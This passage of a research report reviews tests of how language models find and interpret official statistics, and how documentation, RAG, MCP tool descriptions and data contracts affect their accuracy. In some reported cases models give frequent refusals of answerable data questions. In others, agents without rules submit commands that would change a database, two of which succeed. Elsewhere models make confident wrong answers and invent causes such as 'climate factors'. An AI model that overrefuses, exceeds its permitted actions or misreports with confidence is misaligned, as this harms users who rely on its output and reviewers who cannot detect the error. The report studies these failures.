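The models did well on sex, ethnicity and body mass index, which most surveys define in similar ways. No model ever completed the housing tenure task, where the categories are specific to the survey. This fits the idea that models rely on definitions they learned in training and have more difficulty with ones they have to take from the metadata. Tasks with longer prompts also had lower success rates (correlation of −0.75), and most of the extra length was metadata. Complicated variables need more metadata, however, so the correlation does not show that metadata do harm.

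The survey also changed some of its categories over time. For ethnicity, Gemma used labels from the earlier rounds, while the researchers used more general ones from later rounds. Either choice is defensible, but anyone using the file needs to know which labels it contains.

In a further test, the team reduced the instructions to the required variables and their categories. Gemma's share of correct variables fell from 86.2 to 63.1 percent. Some of the new failures were probably reasonable choices that differed from the researchers' own, because the shorter instructions no longer spelled those out.

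These results apply to small models that run on a single computer, and larger ones would probably do better. Human researchers are also an imperfect benchmark. Nixon and colleagues cite a study that found coding errors in a quarter of the papers it examined from leading economics and political science journals.

### Population estimates from US surveys

Mathematica, a US research company, tested larger commercial models on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual survey of households. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) describes the test's 35 questions, which had validated answers. Some required population estimates, for which the model had to select the right people and apply the survey weights. Others required estimates of the effect of one thing on another.

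The models answered under two conditions. In the first, they had no access to the data and could not run code. This was mainly a check for leakage, because a model that gives the right figure without seeing the data has probably memorized it. The errors were large, often large enough to change a decision. In the second, the models could write Python code and run it on the data. Accuracy on the descriptive questions ranged from 75 to 92 percent, depending on the model. According to a companion article, also called *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), ChatGPT 5.1 correctly answered all the questions about causes, but not all those about population estimates.

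The improvement comes from access to data and code, so we can infer little from it about documentation. Nigenda and colleagues do report that poorly labeled variables, ambiguous metadata and weak documentation made every model perform worse. This is a believable observation from people who ran the test, but they do not quantify the effect or describe a comparison in which only the documentation changed.

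Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongDA*, studied what happens when documentation exists but is very long. They took 505 questions from official publications based on 17 US national surveys. The models had the data files and the agencies' documentation, which averaged 263,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They had to find the right variables, weights and populations themselves.

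GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, got about 69 percent right. The marking was lenient. An answer passed if it was within 5 percent of the true value or within 1 of it, so 9 percent passed when the truth was 10. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made no difference, but without the tool that searched the documents for keywords, its score fell to 58 percent. The main difficulty was apparently finding the relevant passage, not doing the calculation. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may search better. The test also used only one year of each survey, so it didn't cover categories that change between years.

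### Which GDP, and from which page?

Members of the public are more likely to type a question into a chatbot than to upload a survey file. On 4 and 5 June 2025, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of AI tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They published the answers in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). They took the correct figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency.

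| Percentage change in 1973 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google search summary | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 or 5.8 | 3.7 or 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

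ChatGPT had found an old ONS page whose data ended in 2018. The ONS has since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points each, but it left the old page online at almost the same web address as the new one. ChatGPT read the page correctly and had no obvious sign that a newer one existed. When asked again on a later day, it declined to answer.

Some of Google's figures, which look much worse, may be correct answers to a different question. Compounding the four ONS figures (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996) gives 1.037, so GDP grew by 3.7 percent over the year to the last quarter of 1973, which is one of the two figures Google gave for that quarter. Google probably reported growth since the same quarter a year earlier, although the question asked for changes from quarter to quarter. Nellis and Furness do not explain these figures, and this reading does not account for the 13.2.

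Other failures were unrelated to definitions. Meta's Llama ran offline and gave a different set of figures in each of four attempts. Claude found the right page, but the view it cited showed annual instead of quarterly data, and Claude gave no figures.

Nellis blamed most of the errors on search tools that picked out-of-date pages. He also told Research Live, in *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, that the question was less simple than expected because "there are lots of different GDPs". The prompt did not mention inflation or seasonal adjustment, so the tools had to guess which series the user wanted.

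This trial used a single question, so, like the World Bank's test of chatbots, it can't show how often current tools go wrong. When the two men tried the tools again in September 2025, Google's search summary and Gemini already agreed with each other.

### Can a model work out the meaning from the values?

Missing documentation would matter much less if a model could infer what a column means from its contents. Helwig tested this with BIRD, a collection of databases whose columns have human-written descriptions. He replaced the table and column names with meaningless ones, left the values unchanged, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro what each column meant. The score is the share of important words in the human description that also appear in the model's answer. This measure is strict, since answers that a separate AI judge considered fully correct scored only 0.55 on average.

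The model scored 0.752 at recovering a column's full name when it could see the original column names, and 0.074 when it could not. Its score for explaining what individual values stood for hardly changed, at 0.296 with the names and 0.243 without. So most of its apparent understanding of the columns came from reading their names.

Some kinds of data can be identified from the values alone. For example, the last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so software can check whether a column holds valid card numbers. But such columns are rare in public data. Helwig scanned 39,157 columns from government portals and other public sources and found only three that passed a check of this type.

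Models can also recognize codes that they saw often in training. Without the list that explains the codes in a database of simulated patients, Gemini correctly interpreted 128 of 134 codes from ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. It declined to interpret any of the 44 drug product codes, which are essentially arbitrary registry numbers.

A model can identify a code as a diagnosis and still fail to count the patients with that diagnosis correctly. When Helwig asked how many patients had a cough, Gemini could not match the word to the right code and drafted a query with no diagnosis filter. The query would have counted all 133 patients in the database, when only 87 had a cough. Helwig's system, Rosetta, detected the missing filter and prompted for confirmation.

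Rosetta runs pattern checks on each column, passes the results to the model, and instructs it to decline when the evidence is weak. Compared with the same model working alone, it described fewer columns but got more of them right:

| Recovering column names, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Share of columns described | Score on those columns |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94% | 0.223 |
| Model inside Rosetta | 42% | 0.475 |

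On the 283 columns that both versions described, Rosetta's descriptions were no better, and on some measures slightly worse. Its whole gain came from leaving out columns that the model would probably have got wrong. Leaving them out is still useful, because a reader who can't tell good descriptions from bad ones is better off without the bad ones.

Other models were less cautious. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Rosetta described 82 percent of the columns, but some descriptions were wrong despite being stated with confidence. For example, it described football players' heights as their weights in kilograms. It also attempted 43 of the 44 drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong. Without Rosetta, Sonnet identified a heartburn medicine as a drug for high blood pressure. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 25 of the 44 codes.

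Helwig concluded that asking a model to abstain is not a reliable safeguard, and added a software rule that blocks any description without supporting evidence. With the rule on, all three models left all 44 drug codes undescribed. But the rule blocked between 99 and 295 column descriptions per model, including some correct ones.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents tend to give a number even after a warning that their data may be faulty. When agents had received such a warning, a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1 to 18.2 percent.

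Helwig tested three models and has no results for the stronger ones now available. A newer model may recognize more code systems or be better at declining to answer. But no model can determine from the values 400, 500 and 600 alone whether the pay is in pounds or dollars, or before or after tax.

### Which errors documentation could prevent

Better documentation would have prevented some of these errors, but others had different causes. In *TrustDABench*, a model asked to compare two staff lists, one of which was missing, reported that they had 0 people in common.

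| Error | Cause | Could documentation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of 399.8 for weekly pay | Nobody told the program what −1 meant | Yes, with one line in a codebook |
| The draft query that counted 133 patients with a cough | The model had no list of diagnosis codes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's 5.0 percent for early 1973 | The search found an old page | Partly: a notice on the old page would have helped |
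| Ministral's "1" in place of "−1" | The model had the codes but wrote a faulty program | No |
| Llama's four sets of GDP figures | The model had no access to the data | No |
| "0" people on both staff lists | The model treated a missing file as an empty one | No |

Many real errors will be harder to classify. If a model overlooks a definition on page 300 of a manual, the agency did document the variable and the model failed to find it, but a shorter or better organized manual might have prevented the error. Even a perfect codebook would not have stopped Ministral from writing a faulty program, although a person comparing the program with the codebook might have noticed the wrong code.

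Most of the tests above did not compare the same model with and without documentation. Mathematica varied access to the data, and the GDP trial compared different tools. Nixon and colleagues varied the instructions, which combined definitions with decisions about how to build each variable.

Helwig's experiments come closest to testing the effect of missing documentation, because he kept the data the same and removed the names, which are the most basic form of documentation. He also tried this with Spider, a standard set of plain-language questions that a model must turn into database queries. With the original names, the model's queries returned the right result 92 percent of the time. With meaningless names, the figure was 42 percent, and the model gave no warning that the other queries were wrong.

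## Ways of delivering documentation to a model

Helwig gave his models the column names by putting them in the prompt. Outside an experiment, documentation has to reach the model some other way, and the choice affects both the model's answer and what a reviewer can check afterwards.

*Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, is a study from the US Digital Corps, a government fellowship program for early-career technologists. It includes the question of what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The answer is in PLACES, a dataset of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). PLACES usually publishes figures two years after the survey, so a model looking for 2018 data should try the 2020 release. For counties, PLACES gives both a crude percentage and one adjusted for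 differences in residents' ages. The difference can matter. For example, in West Lafayette, Indiana, 26.5 percent of adults lacked social support in 2022 on the crude measure and 22.3 percent on the adjusted one.

A model could try to answer the dentist question in four ways.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and web search | The question, plus any pages the search tool picks | A figure the model remembers or copies from a page | Nothing from memory; links from a search |
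| Attached document | The question and the whole document | A figure the model copies from the text | The document, often without the place in it |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | The question and a few passages | An answer based on those passages | The passages, if the system cites or saves them |
| Structured query | The question, descriptions of the available tools, and code lists | A figure from the database, usually with the model's wording around it | The request itself, if the system saves it |

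A saved request is called a query record, and it includes the dataset, filters, codes and version.

### Memory and web search

When a model answers from memory, it works only from the question, and a reviewer has nothing but the answer to examine. A model with a search tool usually decides for itself whether to search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) studied this decision in five commercial models that were instructed to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. This instruction relies on the model to recognize what it doesn't know, so a model that seems to remember a dental figure for Worcester County has no reason to look it up.

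If the model does search, a search engine returns pages, a program extracts their text, and the model writes an answer from that text. Nellis, who ran the trial on UK GDP, told Research Live that it is "slightly arbitrary" which pages the search puts first. A request for "economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7, seven large advanced economies, could lead to any of 20 sources and 11 measures, according to *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), an IMF presentation.

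The extracted text may also lack the numbers. PLACES and USAspending, the federal government's spending database, use JavaScript to load their data after the page opens. Mendoza and colleagues believe that the search tools they tested did not run it, so the tools received pages without the data. An agent that operates a real browser can run the JavaScript. The one the team tried on a USAspending question loaded the pages but set the wrong filters, took more than 16 minutes and gave a wrong answer.

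In July 2025 the team put 40 questions about the two datasets to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), ten times each. When asked for a figure from PLACES, ChatGPT gave wrong answers in 73 percent of trials and Gemini declined to answer in 63 percent. Many of the wrong answers occurred because the models did not account for the two-year lag and looked for 2022 figures in the 2022 release. The models were much better at explaining the data. When asked how PLACES produces its estimates or defines its measures, ChatGPT was right 93 percent of the time and Gemini 88 percent, and both were right every time on the corresponding questions about USAspending.

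Models also refused often in a benchmark based on UNICEF data, which João Pedro Azevedo described at a conference. More than 63 percent of nearly 45,000 responses were outright refusals, according to the World Bank.

Links from a search are a weak record of where a figure came from. Mendoza and colleagues describe a user who checks the sources, sees a link to the PLACES website and trusts the number, although the model queried the data incorrectly or cited PLACES for a figure that was never there. The link shows which site the model cited, but not the release, measure or row.

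### Attaching the whole document

A user can avoid the search by giving the model the right publication. The user and the model then work from the same edition, which a reviewer can open later.

The IMF's statistics department tested this as part of *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) by asking ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the IMF's latest *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and the results.

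| How the team asked | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the publication attached | 5 | 14% |

These percentages probably count individual growth rates, of which each table should have 56 (seven countries times eight years). They can't be shares of completely correct tables, since 34 percent of ten tables is not a whole number. Counting growth rates makes the test look larger than it is. The last row covers about 280 growth rates but only five tables, all from one conversation, where a model can repeat an earlier mistake. Similarly, one good table in the first row may have led to several more.

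The result for the attached publication should be compared with the first row, because both used a single conversation. Accuracy fell from 34 percent in the first row to 14 percent with the publication attached. The drop may be partly due to chance because there were so few prompts, but there is no sign that attaching the publication helped.

A model can receive the right figures and still give wrong ones. When software turns a PDF into text, the numbers in a table can become misaligned with their headings, so a model may take a figure from the neighboring year or country. Long documentation may also cause errors. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on Li and colleagues' survey questions when it could not search the long documentation by keyword.

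For the short term, Tebrake and colleagues recommend starting with broad prompts, then settling on one dataset, and only then asking for particular figures. A reviewer can also see from the conversation which dataset the model settled on before it gave any numbers.

An attached document is a better record than a link, but the reviewer still has to find the source of each figure unless the model's output includes the table and row. For 56 growth rates, this search is most of the work of compiling them by hand.

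### Passages found by RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model only the parts of the documents that seem relevant. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its wording and topic. It also turns the question into an embedding. If *q* is the question's embedding and *p* is a passage's, a common measure of their similarity is *q·p* / (|*q*||*p*|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The program gives the model the passages with the highest scores, and the model writes an answer from them.

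Retrieving passages by their similarity to the question can miss some that the model needs. Suppose an agency used RAG on the CDC's documentation. The dentist question would probably bring up the definition of a dental visit. But the model cannot choose the right release without knowing that each release contains data from two years earlier. The passage explaining this might not mention dentists, Worcester or 2018, so it could easily rank too low to be retrieved.

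Retrieval can also fail when passages are too similar. A paragraph about a country's debt in 2021 and one about its debt in 2022 may differ by little more than a digit. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of 4,138 questions about World Bank economic reports, includes "indicator and temporal collisions" among its examples of failure, in which the system retrieved a passage about the wrong measure or year. The systems tested found the right report more often than the right passage within it.

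Better retrieval would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers gave Qwen the correct material directly, its score from an AI judge rose from 0.41 to 0.61, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 16 to 39 percent. Exact matching counts differently worded answers as wrong, but the model still fell well short by the judge's score.

A model can also change a figure after retrieving it correctly. The World Bank warns that models may round a number to sound natural, merge separate categories or reword a statistic in a way that slightly changes its meaning. The reader then sees a figure close to the official one, cited to the official source.

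RAG is better suited to questions whose answers are text. The IMF's *Statistical Standards Chat (StatSChat)* (2025) answers questions about the IMF's statistical manuals, such as how to classify driver's license fees in a government's accounts. It cites the manual paragraph it relied on, so a statistician can check whether that paragraph supports the answer. The IMF also planned to add a library of answers vetted by experts, which would supply judgement that similarity search cannot. But if the system fails to retrieve an exception on another page, the citations won't show that it is missing.

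### Queries that leave the figure to the database

StatGPT, which the IMF developed with the software company EPAM, gives the model a smaller job. The model doesn't have to produce the statistic, only a request for it:

1. A user asks for data in ordinary language.
2. The model identifies a dataset and the codes that match the request, such as those for the country, indicator and years.
3. It writes a query from those codes.
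4. The statistical agency's API runs the query and returns the published figures.

Tebrake gives an example of what this is meant to prevent. A chatbot produced a debt figure of 117.1, but the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. Since 117.1 matches neither, a reader cannot tell which one it was supposed to represent. A query has to specify one of the two series, and the database returns the number for that series.

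Tebrake and colleagues say that users get the exact published figure "every time". This is a reasonable claim about copying, because the digits come from the database and not from the model's predictions. But the figure may not answer the user's question, just as a valid ECB key could fetch month-end rates instead of averages. In *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the Data Stewards website, Verhulst and Zable note that with poor metadata such a system can return the wrong series, unit or period. For example, it may treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

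Structured queries remove invented and miscopied numbers but leave hidden misinterpretations, which may become more convincing because every figure is genuine.

StatGPT is a single application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets many AI applications connect to many data sources in the same way. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, other large AI companies adopted it, and a revised version came out in July 2026. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination*, the World Bank compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits most devices. An MCP server stands between the AI application and an API, and offers the model a list of tools, each with a written description. Mendoza and colleagues explain the process with the dentist question:

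1. The model checks whether any tool fits the question. It finds one called get_cdc_places_data, whose description states that it fetches data from PLACES.
2. It looks up which parameters the tool requires.
3. It fills them in: the year 2018, the measure DENTIST and the county level.
4. The server turns these parameters into an API request and sends it.
5. The API returns the data to the server, which passes them to the model.
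6. The model writes the answer.

The descriptions in the first two steps are documentation, although a programmer may think of them as part of the software. One public example is in cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, an unofficial server for IMF data. According to its description, the server's tool for listing datasets leaves out historical snapshots, such as the October 2025 edition of the *World Economic Outlook*, unless the model requests them. This default helps prevent the model from quoting an outdated forecast, but it omits the data needed by someone who wants to know what the IMF forecast in October 2025. The description also explains how to include the snapshots. The tool shortens the descriptions of the datasets it lists, and the model has to call another tool to read one in full. A model that chooses a dataset from the shortened descriptions may therefore miss information that would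 have changed its choice.

Official publishers run servers too. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced one for Google's collection of public datasets. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* supplies code lists and instructions for the model along with its tools. The US Census Bureau has published a server, though its chief innovation officer, Luke Keller, told FedScoop that MCP is "one of many answers".

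Models differ in how well they use the information a server provides. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) tested this on a server for Korean law. Looking up a law normally takes two steps, a search for its identification number and then a request for its text. The server's instructions included a table of the 20 most requested laws and their numbers so that models could skip the search. Across 54,000 trials with 24 models, the researchers counted how often a model requested the text directly with the right number. Four Claude models did so in every trial under every condition, but not all of the other 20 did. A model that overlooked the table only had to run an extra search. If the instructions had contained a definition instead, a model that overlooked it could have returned the wrong data.

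The server's builder also decides how much the model receives. The application that the Digital Corps used appeared to reject results larger than about one megabyte, so Mendoza and colleagues advise builders to send a summary first and details on request. They also prefer a few broad tools to one for each of an API's functions, because models have more difficulty selecting from a long list. This advice is practical, but a builder who shortens a response must keep the units and notes.

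Of the four routes, this one can leave the most specific record, but only if the application saves the call and shows it to someone. The parameters in step 3 fit on one line, where a wrong year or measure is easy to see. Mendoza and colleagues recommend logging every call.

### Finding the data and understanding them

The Digital Corps ran its tests in three rounds, with different models and conditions. Its headline result, a rise from 18 to 95 percent, comes only from the last round.

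| Date in 2025 | Model | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | GPT-4.1 | No help, questions asking for a figure | 5% correct |
| 24 July | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No help, questions asking for a figure | 0% correct |
| 28 July | GPT-4.1 | More detailed prompts | 4.2% correct |
| 28 July | GPT-4.1 | Had to write the API request itself | 17% of requests valid |
| 28 July | GPT-4.1 | Received the API's response in the prompt | About 100% correct |
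| 1 August | Claude Sonnet 4 | PLACES, without and with the MCP server | 0% and 100% correct |
| 1 August | Claude Sonnet 4 | USAspending, without and with the MCP server | About 37% and 89.5% correct |

The near-zero baselines are therefore those of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the 18 percent is Claude's. Mendoza and colleagues' summary gives slightly different figures for the near-zero baselines, 0 percent on USAspending and 2.1 percent on PLACES, but these are also close to zero. The 18 and 95 percent appear to be averages of the two datasets in the last two rows. The Digital Corps wrote in its 18 May announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), that accuracy had improved "by 95%", but it had improved *to* 95 percent.

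The USAspending baseline of 37 percent also doesn't measure how well Claude could find figures, because seven of the 19 questions concerned definitions and reporting rules, which a model can often answer from ordinary web pages. With the server running, Claude got 17 of the 19 right. One answer failed because part of the USAspending API was down that day, and another was partly correct.

The second round gives the most informative comparison because the model stayed the same. GPT-4.1 almost never found a figure by itself, but it read the figure correctly when the team pasted the API's response into the prompt. Mendoza and colleagues conclude, convincingly for these questions, that the bottleneck is finding data rather than interpreting them.

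This result is weaker evidence about harder questions. The pasted response already had labels for the year, state and county, and the team had already selected the right records. Many of the questions also specified the dataset, the year and whether they wanted the crude or age-adjusted figure. The model only had to read a labeled value. A question such as "How healthy is Wayne County?" would require the model to choose a measure, and pasting in one response would leave that choice untested. In *AfriEconQA*, models still failed when given the right material, which suggests that interpretation becomes a bottleneck on harder questions.

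A model can also fail to find data because it misunderstands how the data are organized. ChatGPT failed to find the 2022 figure because it misunderstood how PLACES numbers its releases and searched the 2022 release. The team counted this as a retrieval failure, but one sentence of documentation might have prevented it if placed where the model would read it.

An MCP server combines a working connection, software that builds valid requests, and written descriptions, so we can't tell from the pilot or from Mathematica's test how much of the gain came from documentation. It would be a mistake to credit the descriptions with all of it. An agency might also rewrite all its definitions, see no change in chatbots' answers, and wrongly decide that the work was pointless, when the chatbots had never managed to load the page.

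The pilot also found that a server can lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of declining. In earlier trials without a server, ChatGPT had declined 22 percent of questions that asked for a figure, and Gemini 80 percent. With the servers, Claude declined to answer in only 3.4 percent of trials. The team had deliberately included three USAspending questions that its tools could not answer, such as how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020. Claude had sometimes given no answer to these without the server, but with it, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong answer. Three questions are too few to measure how often this happens, but an error that seems to come from an official source is worse for a reviewer than a visible refusal.

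Mendoza and colleagues suggest telling models to decline questions outside a tool's scope, or having the server summarize its limits instead of returning an incomplete answer. They describe these as ideas, not established practice. Either would require someone to write down which questions the data cannot be used to answer, which ordinary documentation often omits.

All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, apart from the IMF's, which appeared in March 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the IMF or Digital Corps test with current models, so the low baselines are probably out of date. Web search had already become much better at some tasks by early 2026. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news, and the best scored over 90 percent when the questions were multiple-choice. However, news stories are plain text and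 multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so these scores are weak evidence of how well chatbots can find one cell in a government database.

NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* reports that the US Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation are developing an open-source tool to measure how accurately models answer from AI-ready data. This tool may provide a better test. Newer models will probably need less help to reach an API, but they will still need documentation stating, for example, that a 2020 release contains 2018 data.

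### Who writes the tool descriptions

Mendoza and colleagues could not find that fact about PLACES on the CDC's methodology page or in its list of frequently asked questions. The API documentation, on an outside company's website, mentions that the 2023 release uses 2021 survey data for 29 measures, but not that every release has the same lag. The people who manage the data knew that it did, so the team concluded that data managers should help design an MCP server from the start and not just review it at the end.

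Outsiders often build MCP servers for an agency's data before the agency does. Several unofficial servers for Census Bureau data and one for USAspending were already in circulation in 2025. An outside programmer can connect to a public API just as the agency can, but has only the published documentation to work from when writing the server's descriptions.

The Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data, ran into the same difficulty when it built MCP servers with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General and Uruguay's digital government agency. The Brazilian pilot covered parliamentary amendments, one of the most requested datasets on the national portal, and the Uruguayan one covered the country's energy balance. The same design worked for both, and connecting the models to the data was fairly easy, but understanding the data took longer than writing the code.

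Before the builders could describe a tool, they had to find out what counted as an amendment in the Brazilian data and whether different types were comparable. In the Uruguayan data, they had to find out whether energy "imports" included energy that only passed through Uruguay or was resold, and whether the figures were provisional. If a programmer had guessed, the tool would have passed the guess on to every model that used it.

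The best descriptions came from testing. The two governments supplied common questions, the builders put them to the system, and someone who knew the data checked the answers. Where an answer was wrong or went too far, the builders rewrote the description. The foundation found this more useful than a general benchmark, but it gives no accuracy figures from before or after the rewriting, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The rewritten descriptions may also fail on questions unlike those tested.

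During a check in Uruguay, a reviewer caught an error that a correct query could not have prevented. When asked about changes in the energy figures, the system attributed them partly to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data. The explanation was plausible, and a citation to the energy dataset would have supported the numbers but not the cause. The reviewer noticed the error because they knew what the dataset contained. The foundation plans to test the system next with ordinary users, most of whom will not know this.

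## Which parts of the documentation make answers more accurate

The Digital Corps pilot could not show how much its written descriptions contributed. Experiments on databases can come closer to showing this, because a researcher can delete and restore a definition while keeping the data, the question and the model the same.

### From a question to a query

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose a staff table has a column called "ctype" that contains 1, 2 and 3, and somebody asks how many permanent employees the company has. A model might write "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM staff WHERE ctype = 1", which counts the rows with code 1. If 1 means temporary rather than permanent, the query still runs without an error but counts the wrong people.

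*TAHOE* (2026) divides failures into syntax errors, which the database rejects, and semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Missing definitions mostly cause semantic errors, which only a person or a comparison with the correct answer can detect.

Researchers usually score text-to-SQL by execution accuracy. They run the model's query and a reference query written by an expert, and count the answer as correct if both return the same results. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, define it as

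EX = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*R*(*Ŷ*ᵢ) ≡ *R*(*Y*ᵢ*)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *Ŷ*ᵢ is the model's query for question *i*, *Y*ᵢ* is the reference query, and *R* gives the results of running a query. The term after the sum sign is 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't.

A wrong query can be marked correct by chance, and the reference query can itself be wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, had graduate students check the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, the benchmark that Helwig used, and corrected 412 of them, more than a quarter. The corrections raised the measured accuracy of the team's own system on those 412 questions from 44.7 to 65.8 percent. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) estimates that 17.5 percent of another set of 508 questions had a suspected fault in the reference query. Such faults matter less when the same model answers the same questions with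 and without documentation, because they affect both scores.

Execution accuracy is also a stricter measure than the share of queries that run. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes a system for undocumented databases that learns from past queries how the tables are related. On a public benchmark, 95.7 percent of its queries ran, compared with 60.8 percent for a system based on similarity search. The gap was much smaller when an AI judge compared the two systems' queries, preferring the new system's on 45.5 percent of questions and the older system's on 34.0 percent. On questions with one clear answer, the judge usually preferred a human-written query to the new system's. Many of the additional queries that ran were probably wrong.

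### Tests with and without documentation

Researchers have known for years that documentation raises accuracy. Ye (2026) recounts in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* that BIRD's short evidence notes raised GPT-4's accuracy by 20 points, and that database documentation doubled accuracy in KaggleDBQA. In a third study, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 16 to 54 percent when it queried an insurance database through an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in the data and how they relate.

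*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 100 questions about a retail dataset. They saw the names and structure of the tables, either alone or with a four-kilobyte document (roughly a page or two) containing definitions of the measures and instructions for interpreting ambiguous terms such as "sales". Accuracy was 45.5 to 50.5 percent without the document and 67.7 to 68.7 percent with it. It did not differ significantly between the models in either condition, so on this dataset the document mattered more than the choice of model.

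Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which makes software for this purpose, but the gain is similar in size to BIRD's. Even with the document, almost a third of the answers were wrong. The accuracy figures do not measure whether the document made wrong answers easier for a reader to recognize.

### Separating the definitions from the tools

A system that supplies documentation usually also adds search tools, instructions to use them, and a shorter list of tables. Ye calls these additions scaffolding and set out to separate them from semantic content, which explains what codes and columns mean and how to calculate each measure.

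The test used DABStep, a benchmark from the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face. Its database has 138,236 card transactions and a table of fee rules, and comes with a manual of about 22,000 characters. Most of the hard questions depend on the manual's convention that an empty field in a fee rule means the rule applies to every value of that field. A model that reads an empty field as "unknown" leaves out rules that apply and calculates the wrong fee.

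Ye wrote a data contract, a structured file with definitions, formulas and rules about what the model may do to the database, using the manual and a short description of the dataset. A model could look up one definition at a time. Ye then used a script to blank out every definition, description and formula, leaving the names, tools, instructions and rules unchanged. When a model looked up fees in this version, the lookup returned only a notice that no documentation was available.

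Each of four models answered the questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of hard questions they got right.

| What the model had | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table and column names, three basic tools | 13.9 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Nine tools, instructions and rules, but empty definitions | 19.3 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 51.2 |
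| Three basic tools, with the whole manual in the prompt | 22.9 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 50.3 |
| Nine tools, instructions and rules, with full definitions | 55.1 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 77.4 |

There were 332 hard questions, or 226 for DeepSeek, because its provider cut off part of the run.

The second and fourth rows differ only in the definitions, which added between 26 and 36 points for every model. The empty tools added about 5 points for GLM, nothing for DeepSeek and 14 or 15 points for the two more capable models. These gains are surprising, but Ye's transcripts show that the models searched harder after being told that nothing was available. This made the empty tools the most expensive condition to run for both Sonnet and GPT-5.6.

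Sonnet answered 79 hard questions correctly with the manual pasted in and 76 without it, but it gained 45 points when it could look up definitions written from that manual.

Ye concludes that organizations should write down the meaning of their data before building retrieval tools, and should prepare ready-made calculations only for measures that models fail to work out from the definitions. To estimate what such calculations could achieve, Ye turned the contract's formulas into database views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The views gave the reference answer to all 176 questions they covered. Models that had to build the calculations from the definitions got 60.8, 62.7, 73.9 and 94.9 percent of these right, in the order of the table, so the views could improve the strongest model's score only slightly. That model got only 56.1 percent right on questions that required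 further reasoning, such as what would have happened under different fees.

Models given the contract's rules submitted no commands that would have changed the database, whether or not they also had the definitions. Models without the rules submitted 166 such commands, two of which succeeded.

### How far the result extends

The full contract did better than the pasted manual on hard questions about fees, the subject it described. These made up 294 of the 332 hard questions. The contract did no better on the other 38, and on the easy questions the manual did better for all four models.

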